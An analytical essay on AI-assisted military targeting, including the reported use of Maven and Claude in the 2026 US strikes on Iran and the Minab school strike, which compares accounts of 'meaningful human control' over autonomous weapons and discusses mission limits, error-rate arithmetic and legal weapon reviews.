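The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. By early March US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data and said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he told reporters that humans are "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. These statements establish that AI helped with targeting and that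 people approved the strikes, but not how long reviewers took or how many proposals they rejected.

Secondhand reports go further. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. A commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

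Software can "support" a strike without proposing the target, for example by picking the nearest aircraft for a target that people listed in 2015. The Decoder writes that Maven with Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while CSIS says only that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets rather than fixed ones already on its lists.

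A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each. Seven people on duty at all times could have spent ten minutes on every target, and reviewers may have examined many of the targets long before the war. Former officials in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) worry that people cannot keep up, which is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. One of them, Steven Feldstein, says armies use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Using them this way increases the total number of mistaken attacks unless the error rate falls at least as fast as the number of targets grows.

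### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. The reported findings point to old data and to people who did not act on warnings, although many people immediately suspected AI.

The United States had listed the site as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noted in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note went unseen because military computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Officials told the Washington Post that the initial investigation appeared to show that the US military had carried out the strike (article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

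Three sources then told CNN that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Harici, citing the same CNN report, adds that the warnings were automatic messages in the database and that nobody could add a target to a strike list without a senior officer's approval. If the sources are right, this was close to the reverse of automation bias, because the software correctly flagged a problem in a warning that an officer could have read in a few seconds, and people overrode it.

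A check of about ten minutes might also have exposed the mistake. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. But final reviewers who had only the outdated file would have had little reason to check.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the people who build target lists, not AI. They spoke in March, before investigators had finished. The findings reached Central Command in April, but an official told reporters that it then needed more time because the failures went back years. Amnesty International UK has asked for the inquiry to examine whether AI played a part at any step. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence proves the attackers did not take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab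 school in Iran* similarly points to an apparent failure to verify the target. Both criticisms hold whether or not AI was involved.

Earlier checks of this kind have weakened in the US military. The Pentagon's own watchdog found that the department had not fully implemented any of its required measures for reducing civilian harm, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). The department's civilian-protection centre has also shed most of its employees, abandoned a database of records and been developing an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

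Maven's link to a disputed 2019 attack in Syria is better documented. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander decided to treat it as hostile, but without the detection the commander might not have faced that decision. Shabibi also finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the number of US strikes it aided there is classified, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from other changes in the campaign.

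### Autonomous in effect?

Suppose an officer approves 180 entries on a target list in an hour, and would have approved the same 180 if 18 of them had named the wrong people. The approval is then nominal, meaning that the officer can refuse but learns nothing that could lead to a refusal. Critics can fairly say that the software has selected the targets and that the system is autonomous in effect. It may be more dangerous than some weapons that meet the definition of autonomous. Phalanx fires without approval, but only at objects heading for the ship, whereas a list of suspected militants can lead to a strike on any house in a city.

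The reply is that a person still holds the authority and the legal duty. A commander can send back a proposed target, order a smaller bomb or wait until the target's family has gone out, and nobody can do any of that with an autonomous weapon that has lost its communications link. The duty to take feasible precautions still applies in full. If ten more minutes were available and nobody had examined the evidence earlier, a commander could hardly defend a 20-second check by pointing to the software. An army can also correct rushed checks without changing the software, by adding reviewers or setting a minimum review time.

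The reply is right about the law, and it gives a good reason not to call these systems autonomous weapons, since a careless officer might use the label as an excuse. But it does not address the factual complaint, because authority to refuse a target protects a wrongly listed man only if somebody is likely to discover the error. Armies could measure that likelihood in rehearsals by mixing known errors into a list and comparing how often officers reject the errors with how often they reject correct targets.

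The distinction matters because many rules depend on whether a weapon can attack without a person. Software that proposes targets cannot, so it generally falls outside the US directive on autonomous weapons and the GGE's text, which describes systems that engage targets "without intervention by a human being". Anthropic's contract terms left the same gap. They restricted the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the company refused a Pentagon demand to remove that restriction. Claude could still help to identify targets in Iran, as the Wall Street Journal reported, because people approved the strikes.

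The general law of armed conflict covers such strikes whatever software the attacker used, but it sets no minimum review time and does not require armies to publish error rates. States have begun to discuss military AI more broadly in a new UN forum, separate from the talks on autonomous weapons, according to *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026).

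## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

An officer who approves 180 names an hour is in the loop for every strike but may not have judged any of them. People usually say that such an approval lacks "meaningful human control". Governments, campaigners and armed forces have used the term since 2013 without agreeing on how much a person must know about an attack, when they must know it, or whether they must be able to stop it.

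### Where the phrase came from

In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence discussed drones that search an area and report targets to a supervisor. The ministry considered it "only a small technical step" to let such a drone fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, and expected this to be legal if the system properly assessed the law's requirements. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control".

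The campaign group Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), asked a month later how both statements could be true. People set at least some limits on every weapon's mission, so "human control" excludes nothing until somebody explains it. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting any particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
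- **Action.** A person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

One attack may include several objects. But Article 36 argues that control stops being meaningful when a single weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

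Later that year, in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the group described a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon never fires without this person, but they add nothing to the decision. Many later writers have used the same example.

The phrase spread within months. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, it became a major theme at the CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, which delegations from 87 countries attended. Five European states, including Germany and Norway, strongly supported requiring such control over each attack. Diplomats could use the phrase without understanding how the weapons work or agreeing on which ones count as autonomous. It also committed them to very little, so it could be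 endorsed both by governments that wanted a ban and by governments that believed their existing weapons already complied.

People soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that speakers might now mean control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, also found two views of what the concept was for. Some people treated it as a guide to designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. Others wanted a new rule, which a weapon could break even if it complied with all existing law.

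### A radar hunt as a test case

The main accounts are easiest to compare by applying them to the same attack. Suppose a commander sends one loitering munition to a 10-by-10-kilometre area of countryside where intelligence reports have placed enemy air-defence radars. For 30 minutes, it may dive on the source of any transmission that matches its library of hostile radars. If it finds no match, it destroys itself. Like Harpy, it detects only radio waves. Nobody approves the target it selects, and there is no link for recalling the munition.

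Many air-defence radars are mounted on lorries. At 40 km/h, one could cross the square in 15 minutes and start transmitting beside a clinic that had no radar near it when the munition took off.

### Knowing enough before the launch

The launch meets Article 36's requirement of action, because the commander ordered it. It can meet the requirement of accountability if the army holds the commander responsible for the result. It is less clear whether it meets the requirement of information. Article 36 discussed a similar weapon, an artillery shell that searches an area for the heat of an engine and strikes the first match, which might be a tractor or a school bus. The group neither approved nor rejected these shells, but argued that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else the weapon might hit, and to cancel the attack if necessary.

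A hundred square kilometres for half an hour is a much larger task. The commander would have to know about every place a radar could be set up, not just the sites in the intelligence report. That might be possible in a desert, but it probably isn't in farmland with villages.

Horowitz and Scharre began with weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer then guides the missile. Unlike the person with the fire button, the pilot weighs the sensor reading against their own knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation. Horowitz and Scharre derived three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that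 they act lawfully. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

None of this requires the ability to recall the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre accept that fire-and-forget weapons can be under effective control if trained operators understand how they behave and where they fail. The radar hunt could therefore pass, provided that the intelligence is recent, the square holds few civilians, and testers have established how often the receiver mistakes other transmitters for hostile radars. Horowitz and Scharre don't say how recent the intelligence must be, which is the main difficulty with a radar on a lorry because it can move after it has been located.

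Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, would question the focus on one commander. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2019 paper in which Ekelhof showed that people exercise control throughout the targeting cycle, not just when a weapon is fired. Bombing raids already work this way. Horowitz and Scharre describe a pilot who attacks a fixed target that lawyers, staff and commanders chose earlier. The pilot is responsible for carrying out the mission but not for selecting the target.

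On this view, an investigator could not tell from the launch alone whether people were in control of the radar hunt. The investigator would ask who vetted the radar signatures, who checked the square for civilians, who set the half-hour limit and whether a lawyer saw the plan. If each person did their part well, people could be in control of the attack even though none of them knew everything and nobody saw the radar.

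### Judging and stopping the attack itself

Noel Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that campaigns for limits on these weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) distinguishes five levels of human control, based on what a person does when a specific attack begins.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
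|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

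The verdict on level 3 is surprising because a person approves every attack. Sharkey argues that people reasoning quickly and automatically tend to accept whatever is suggested to them and ignore evidence that isn't in view. For example, a man firing a rifle may look like a fighter to someone who hasn't seen the wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey also cites an experiment by Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

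That evidence supports a warning about level 3 better than it supports a ban. The levels are defined by who proposes and who decides, and they don't account for how long the operator spends on the decision. An operator who spends an hour checking one suggestion may well judge better than one who picks from a list in 20 seconds, and Sharkey concedes that people are tempted to take the top entry in a ranked list.

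Sharkey covers time separately, as one of five conditions that every attack must meet. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area when starting the specific attack, be able to perceive and react to changes, think actively about the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to abort quickly. The radar hunt is at level 5 and fails several of these conditions. Adding a video link and a veto would only move it to level 4. To satisfy Sharkey, a person would have to choose the particular radar after considering what is around it.

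The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini use nearly the same levels but first identify three roles for the person. As a *safeguard against failure*, the person catches errors before they kill civilians. As a *bearer of accountability*, the person is someone a court can hold responsible if the attack is a crime. As a *moral agent*, the person, rather than a machine, makes the decision about human lives.

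They think no single level of control suits every weapon, so they propose if–then rules based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. A veto might be enough for a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles. Approval might be enough when planners have already chosen the target and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so weapons with these features need more control.

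Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the area and the time are so narrow that people have in effect chosen the target. If a crew fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, the crew has still chosen the target. The radar hunt is far from meeting this condition, because the weapon loiters, its target probably has soldiers inside, and other vehicles can drive into the square. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry more about the nine hours for which Harpy NG can search, but half an hour is long enough for the lorry to reach the clinic. Their default rule therefore excludes the attack, although states could in principle agree on an exception.

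### Responding to human reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract test in 2018, with two conditions that Wood (2026) quotes and criticises in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These can include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank. *Tracing* requires that what the system does leads back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

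The munition responds to one reason for attacking, a hostile radar transmission. If it works like Harpy, it also responds to one reason for stopping, because it breaks off when the radar goes silent. A commander who could see the clinic would hold fire, but the munition dives whether or not the clinic is there, so it fails the tracking condition. It can still pass the tracing condition if the commander understood what the receiver cannot detect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that autonomous weapons in general fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

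Wood thinks this demands too much of a machine. If you set an office thermostat and forget that a visitor has an illness that makes cold air dangerous, the thermostat won't respond to the illness, but it is still under your control and the fault is yours. International law likewise doesn't require a weapon to respond to reasons. Wood thinks people exercise control through the limits they set beforehand. An anti-tank weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers may be unusable near a building site but acceptable elsewhere. By this standard, the radar hunt is under human control if the commander chooses a place and time where the munition's inability to detect civilians is unlikely to matter.

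The two positions are closer than they look, because much depends on what counts as "the system". The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) quotes a version of the tracking condition in which the system includes the human operators and their interfaces. On that version, if a commander plans to keep the munition away from villages, the commander and munition together respond to the reason for avoiding them. The lorry remains a problem, since nothing in the combined system can respond to a change after launch. Wood accepts that longer times and distances between launch and impact will probably require greater precautions.

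### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each test to the radar hunt. The people who devised the tests addressed such cases only in general terms.

| Account | Verdict on the radar hunt | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Doubtful, better over a small and well-known area | What the commander knows about the square |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Can pass | An informed decision, a tested weapon and trained people |
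| Ekelhof | Open until one examines the planning | The work of everyone in the targeting process |
| Sharkey | Fails | Nobody chooses the radar or can stop the attack |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails unless states agree on an exception | Loitering, and too large an area for the time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking, can pass tracing | No response to civilians near the radar |
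| Wood | Can pass | The limits set before launch |

Everyone in the table could agree on what the munition can do, and they differ mainly over when a person has to exercise judgement. Horowitz and Scharre, and Wood, hold that judgement at launch can be enough. The commander estimates what might change in half an hour, much as an artillery officer does for the time a shell is in the air. Sharkey requires judgement about the specific attack, which in this case begins when the munition finds a radar.

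Timing matters a great deal, as two changes to the case show. If an operator could watch each radar on video for ten minutes, choose which one to attack and still be able to break off the dive, the attack could satisfy every account. If the commander instead limited the search to two minutes and one square kilometre of empty desert, Article 36 would have much less to object to, and so would Amoroso and Tamburrini. Sharkey would still object, because software would still choose the target.

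The accounts also differ over what control is meant to achieve. Better intelligence about the square can partly replace an operator if the aim is to protect civilians, but it cannot if the aim is for a person to decide about each life. The view that a person should decide is a moral claim and needs its own defence.

### Can control be scored?

A number would make these comparisons simpler. Nayak and colleagues offer one for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. They rate a weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and take a weighted sum:

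control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

Understanding measures how well the deploying state has analysed the weapon's behaviour, and prediction measures whether that state can list the targets in advance. Override measures whether a designated person can abort, time is how long they have to do so, and audit measures whether a reviewable record survives. Override has the largest weight because the ability to abort is considered a primary difference between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy.

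A weapon that nobody can stop, but that scores 1 on everything except override, would get a total of 0.70, which sounds like the score of a fairly well-controlled weapon, even with a 0 for override.

Nayak and colleagues do not accept 0.70 as a pass in their main example, where the bar is 0.875. They calculate the bar from *π*, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R*, the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which they set at 15:

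bar = 0.70 × *π* + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*)

With *π* at 0.85, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28 = 0.875. But it falls as *π* falls, and is below 0.70 when *π* is less than 0.6. Judged only on the total, a weapon nobody could stop would pass even if one of its targets had a 50% chance of being civilian.

The paper guards against this with a separate check on each dimension. Override must reach 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93, so the unstoppable weapon fails whatever its total. This is a sensible repair, but it makes the separate checks matter more than the total, because a weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another.

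Changing the weights would also change the result. If override had a weight of 0.15, the weapon that cannot be overridden would score 0.85, and with a weight of 0.45 it would score 0.55. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and found no published study that asked experts to set weights for these dimensions.

The scale does not count whether a person chose the target, which is what most people have in mind when they say that the soldier with the unguided anti-tank rocket is in control. The rocket would score 0.50 because the soldier understands it and knows the target. It would earn nothing more, because nobody can stop it in flight, there is almost no time to try, and it keeps no record. That score is lower than the one for the unstoppable weapon that picks its own targets. The scale is not meant for the rocket, since it excludes weapons for which a person authorises each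 action, but that exclusion is why it leaves out the choice of target.

Assessors could also disagree about the ratings. For the radar hunt, one might give prediction a 1 because the library lists every signature the munition may attack. Another might give it 0.5 because nobody can list the radars that will be there. This difference alone changes the total by 0.125.

Nayak and colleagues tested their scoring instructions by having three separate runs of a language model score the same cases. The three runs gave similar scores, but they rated an imaginary, well-governed defensive system at 0.80 to 0.82, while the researchers had given it 0.91. As a result, the only system designed to pass failed. The researchers had rated eleven real cyber operations between 0.19 and 0.66, and the model rated all of them lower, so they still failed. Such scores may help to identify weapons that are plainly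 out of control, but they are too uncertain to certify a weapon that scores close to the pass mark.

### Too vague, too strict, or aimed at the wrong moment

The oldest complaint about "meaningful human control" is that it is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the phrase could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, wants states to adopt the standard for all weapons but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement". The Lieber Institute reports that the United States has objected to the word "control" as well as "meaningful", arguing that talk of control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties.

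A defender of the phrase can reply that the law of war already depends on vague terms. Nobody can say exactly how much civilian harm is "excessive" or which precautions are "feasible", yet commanders and courts apply both. The existing definitions of meaningful human control also overlap considerably. Hepworth and colleagues report four features that earlier reviews found in them: trained and informed operators, a means of intervening in time, a well-tested and predictable weapon, and a system of accountability. Horowitz and Scharre's account includes most of these but does not require that operators be able to intervene after launch, which is why the accounts disagree about the radar hunt. The phrase is vague, but mostly on this point. The Lieber Institute's article suggests a more modest use for it, as a framework for weapons reviews and safeguards before deployment, because a test of meaningful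 human control may not work in combat.

Other critics find the standard too strict. In 2014 ICRAC asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre answered that armies have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that even a weapon as old as the thrown rock cannot be recalled after release. They also counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can fire under human supervision without a button press for each target. Sharkey's levels would rule out using these systems in that mode. Wood calls some versions of the standard a "ban in disguise" and argues that requiring direct control over individual attacks would rule out anti-missile guns and perhaps munitions that scatter over an area.

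Some supporters of meaningful human control say openly that it rules out autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argues that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control over individual attacks. ICRAC (2018) told the GGE that a weapon under meaningful human control would no longer be autonomous.

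The comparison with a rock also has limits. A rock lands where it was thrown within seconds, while the munition spends half an hour searching for a target. The ability to recall a weapon matters more the longer it searches, so a rule could require it for the munition but not for the rock. Long use by armies also does not show that a weapon is acceptable. Anti-personnel mines were standard for decades before most states agreed to ban them. The objection succeeds against a requirement of full awareness in every attack, but it is much weaker against Article 36's wording, which requires only adequate information.

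A third group of critics thinks the operator is the wrong person to focus on. If control means only pressing the final button, an army can meet the standard by putting a tired operator in front of a screen. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that operators may in some ways have the least control, because designers and commanders have already made so many of the decisions. That fits the evidence from air defence, where crews had to work with software faults and with drills that other people had chosen.

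Judging human control over the whole process is risky because everyone may assume that someone else has checked. Many people had a part in targeting the school in Minab, yet an analyst's note that the site had changed went unseen. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. They argue that a state must take care to protect civilians throughout an attack, and a plan made in advance does not change when civilians appear. If many people share control, one of them probably still needs to confirm that the others have done their work, and be able to refuse to launch if they haven't.

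### Command, embedded judgement and mindfulness

Diplomats in the GGE have moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older phrase too political. Other writers want to change the idea as well as the words.

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", a term they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt. In Devitt's version, people would decide in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations, much as patients use advance directives to say how doctors should treat them. Hepworth and colleagues base theirs on mission command, with the machine as the subordinate. They argue that "control" suggests constant supervision, which removes the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

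An imaginary ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital illustrates the idea. The commander orders it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

That is probably the right result for an ambulance, but it would be alarming for the radar hunt. A munition that found no radar in its square and went 7% beyond the boundary to find one could be searching over a village the commander had deliberately left out. The limits on an attack often exist to protect people the machine cannot detect, and approving the strike afterwards cannot undo it. If the munition treated its limits as absolute, the radar hunt would fit the idea of command well, but command would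 then differ little from Wood's control through limits set in advance. Hepworth and colleagues themselves accept that the mutual trust on which mission command relies does not apply to machines.

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* used an earlier proposal, "embedded human judgement", to argue that experts should trace human judgement through a weapon's whole life cycle. Just Security's article divides that life cycle into design, command and operation, and looks for the judgements people make at each stage. For the radar hunt, this would include the engineers who decided how close a match has to be. A test of the launch decision could easily overlook them. The approach is good for finding where a mistake began but less useful for deciding whether an attack may go ahead, because every weapon, even a landmine, contains somebody's judgement.

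Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, takes nearly the opposite approach, concentrating on the user's mind. An army can install a kill switch that nobody intends to use and still call its control meaningful. "Mindful" control requires the user to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to notice when tiredness, stress or bias is affecting their judgement. The weapon's display could help, for instance by making the user check another source for signs of civilians before approving an attack. Investigators could later ask whether the user was attentive and whether they trusted the software without question.

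This applies directly to the officer with 180 names an hour, because, as Holland Michel writes, "It is impossible to rush a mindful act." Mindfulness would be harder to measure than the article suggests, since an army can record how long somebody looked at a video but not how carefully they thought about it. Mindfulness also cannot make up for missing information. A commander might think hard about the radar hunt before launch and still know nothing about the lorry, and during the half-hour after launch there is no user whose attention could help.

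*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, suggests separating two demands that all these phrases tend to combine: control over the weapon and human involvement in the attack. People may want human involvement for reasons unrelated to control, such as the fear that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers are not at risk. If those reasons are good, states could make a separate rule requiring a minimum of human involvement. A commander might then have excellent control over the radar hunt, in Wood's sense, and still break the rule. People could debate whether that rule is justified without broadening the definition of "meaningful".

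## How is control built into a weapon and a mission?

The commander in the radar hunt limited the munition to half an hour and an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. People who disagree about whether that amounts to meaningful control can still work out how much such limits reduce the risk of a wrong attack. Armies can also set several other limits.

### Three kinds of limit

The people who launch an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, treat this unpredictability as the core problem. They describe three kinds of limit that reduce it:

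- **Limits on the weapon's use** restrict what it may attack, how long and how widely it may search, and how much force it may apply. They include fail-safes, which stop the weapon if it leaves its area, exceeds its time or malfunctions.
- **Limits on the environment** keep civilians and friendly troops apart from the weapon. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio, for example, and an army can fence off a field.
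- **Limits through human–machine interaction** give a trained person the means to watch the weapon and intervene.

Any one of these limits can fail. Nobody can supervise a buried landmine, so armies relied on fences and warning signs, which Boulanin and colleagues judge ineffective at protecting civilians. They conclude that most situations need all three kinds of limit, and that when one is weak the others have to be tighter. This conclusion is informed judgement, based partly on a 2019 workshop in which experts worked through fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air. It does not come from measuring which limits work.

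### What each limit changes

Suppose a drone searches country roads for rocket launchers and may attack them without approval. Twelve civilian vehicles an hour enter its search area, and each has a 2% chance of a false match. In 30 minutes six vehicles pass. The chance that all six pass safely is 0.98 multiplied by itself six times, or about 89%, which leaves an 11% chance of at least one false match. For *n* vehicles and a false-match rate *f*, the formula is

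chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the drone searches for six hours over an area four times as large, and traffic grows in proportion to the area, 288 vehicles pass. With the same software, the chance of at least one false match is then 99.7%, and the average number of false matches is nearly six.

The table shows the effect of further limits, assuming the drone carries several munitions, attacks everything it matches and meets no real launcher.

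| Plan | 30 minutes: chance of a false match | 30 minutes: average wrong attacks | Six hours, larger area: chance of a false match | Six hours, larger area: average wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further limit | 11% | 0.12 | 99.7% | 5.8 |
| Cap of one engagement | 11% | 0.11 | 99.7% | 1.0 |
| Narrower target profile (0.5% false matches) | 3% | 0.03 | 76% | 1.4 |
| Emptier area (2 vehicles an hour instead of 12) | 2% | 0.02 | 62% | 1.0 |
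| Narrower profile and emptier area | 0.5% | 0.005 | 21% | 0.2 |

The one-attack cap makes little difference in the short mission, because the drone will seldom make a second mistake. In the long mission it prevents nearly five wrong attacks, but it doesn't make the first one less likely. On average, the first mistake comes after 50 vehicles, just over an hour into the flight, and the drone then has no attack left for a real launcher.

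A narrower profile might match only launchers with their tubes raised. It would spare more lorries but miss every launcher driving with its tubes down. Moving the search to an emptier area does not reduce accuracy, but it is useful only if the launchers are there.

A time limit on each flight protects civilians only if the commander uses the pause before the next launch to check new images and decide whether to cancel it. Without that check, twelve consecutive half-hour flights over the original area expose 72 vehicles to the drone and carry a 77% chance of at least one false match, the same as one six-hour flight.

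The formula also assumes that each vehicle's result is independent of the others. But errors cluster, because whatever confuses a recogniser about one vehicle tends to confuse it about the next. Suppose the 2% is an average over all days, where one day in ten is wet and has a false-match rate of 20%, and dry days have no false matches. The chance of at least one false match in the short mission is then about 7% over all days, down from 11%, but it is 74% on a wet day. The long mission would produce about 58 false matches on a wet day instead of six, and every other drone with the same software would be making the same kind of mistake. A planner who has only the average would not know to keep the drones on the ground when it rains.

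Traffic also comes in clusters. If shelling starts and 60 vehicles flee through the area in the same half hour, the chance of at least one false match rises to 70%, even if the recogniser performs as well as it did in tests.

### Who decides, and what record remains

Different people set these limits, some years before the flight. The table follows the stages the GGE identified in 2018, as Boulanin and colleagues summarise them. The limits and records are examples for the launcher drone.

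| Stage | Who decides | A limit they might set | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Defence ministry officials | Launchers only, never people on foot | Written requirement |
| Development | Engineers, advised by lawyers | A boundary and a timer that the user can set | Design file and software version |
| Testing and approval | Testers, legal reviewers and a senior official | Rural areas in dry weather | Test results, legal opinion and signed approval |
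| Mission planning | Commander, with planners and a legal adviser | One area, 30 minutes, one attack | Mission order, with the traffic estimate and its date |
| Use | Operator, under the commander | Break off if a bus comes close | Log of video, matches, commands and link status |
| Review afterwards | Commander and analysts, or investigators | No more flights with this software version | Damage assessment and updated error rate |

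Early decisions restrict later ones. If the engineers leave out the timer, no commander can set it to 30 minutes. For Boulanin and colleagues, the most basic design requirement is that users can restrict how the weapon operates. They also recommend trials with the soldiers who will use the weapon, to find out whether they can understand it and intervene in practice. But an engineer cannot know which road will be crowded on a particular morning, and Boulanin and colleagues insist that work at the early stages cannot replace judgement about the specific attack.

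Choosing launchers as the target also reduces the risk that the target will have become a civilian object by the time of the strike. The ICRC points out that this is much less likely to happen with a tank, a military radar or a warship than with a bus the military has borrowed. It wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Even under that restriction, the drone could mistake a timber lorry for a launcher, so testers still have to measure the false-match rate.

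Testers need many civilian vehicles to show that a recogniser rarely flags them wrongly. If it wrongly flags none of 150, they can be about 95% confident that its true false-match rate is below 2%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.5%, they need 600 vehicles with no false matches. Both results apply only to vehicles and conditions like those in the test.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US directive on autonomous weapons requires training and doctrine that enable operators and commanders to understand a system's capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions. The Pentagon must also review both periodically.

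### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) reports that some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons during the drafting, but the idea did not win wide support.

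Goussac and Liivoja (2026) note in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that the United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol but conduct reviews as national policy. They argue that every state has a duty to conduct reviews, whether or not it has joined the protocol, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to ensure respect for humanitarian law. They read that duty as also covering software that changes after an army has started using it.

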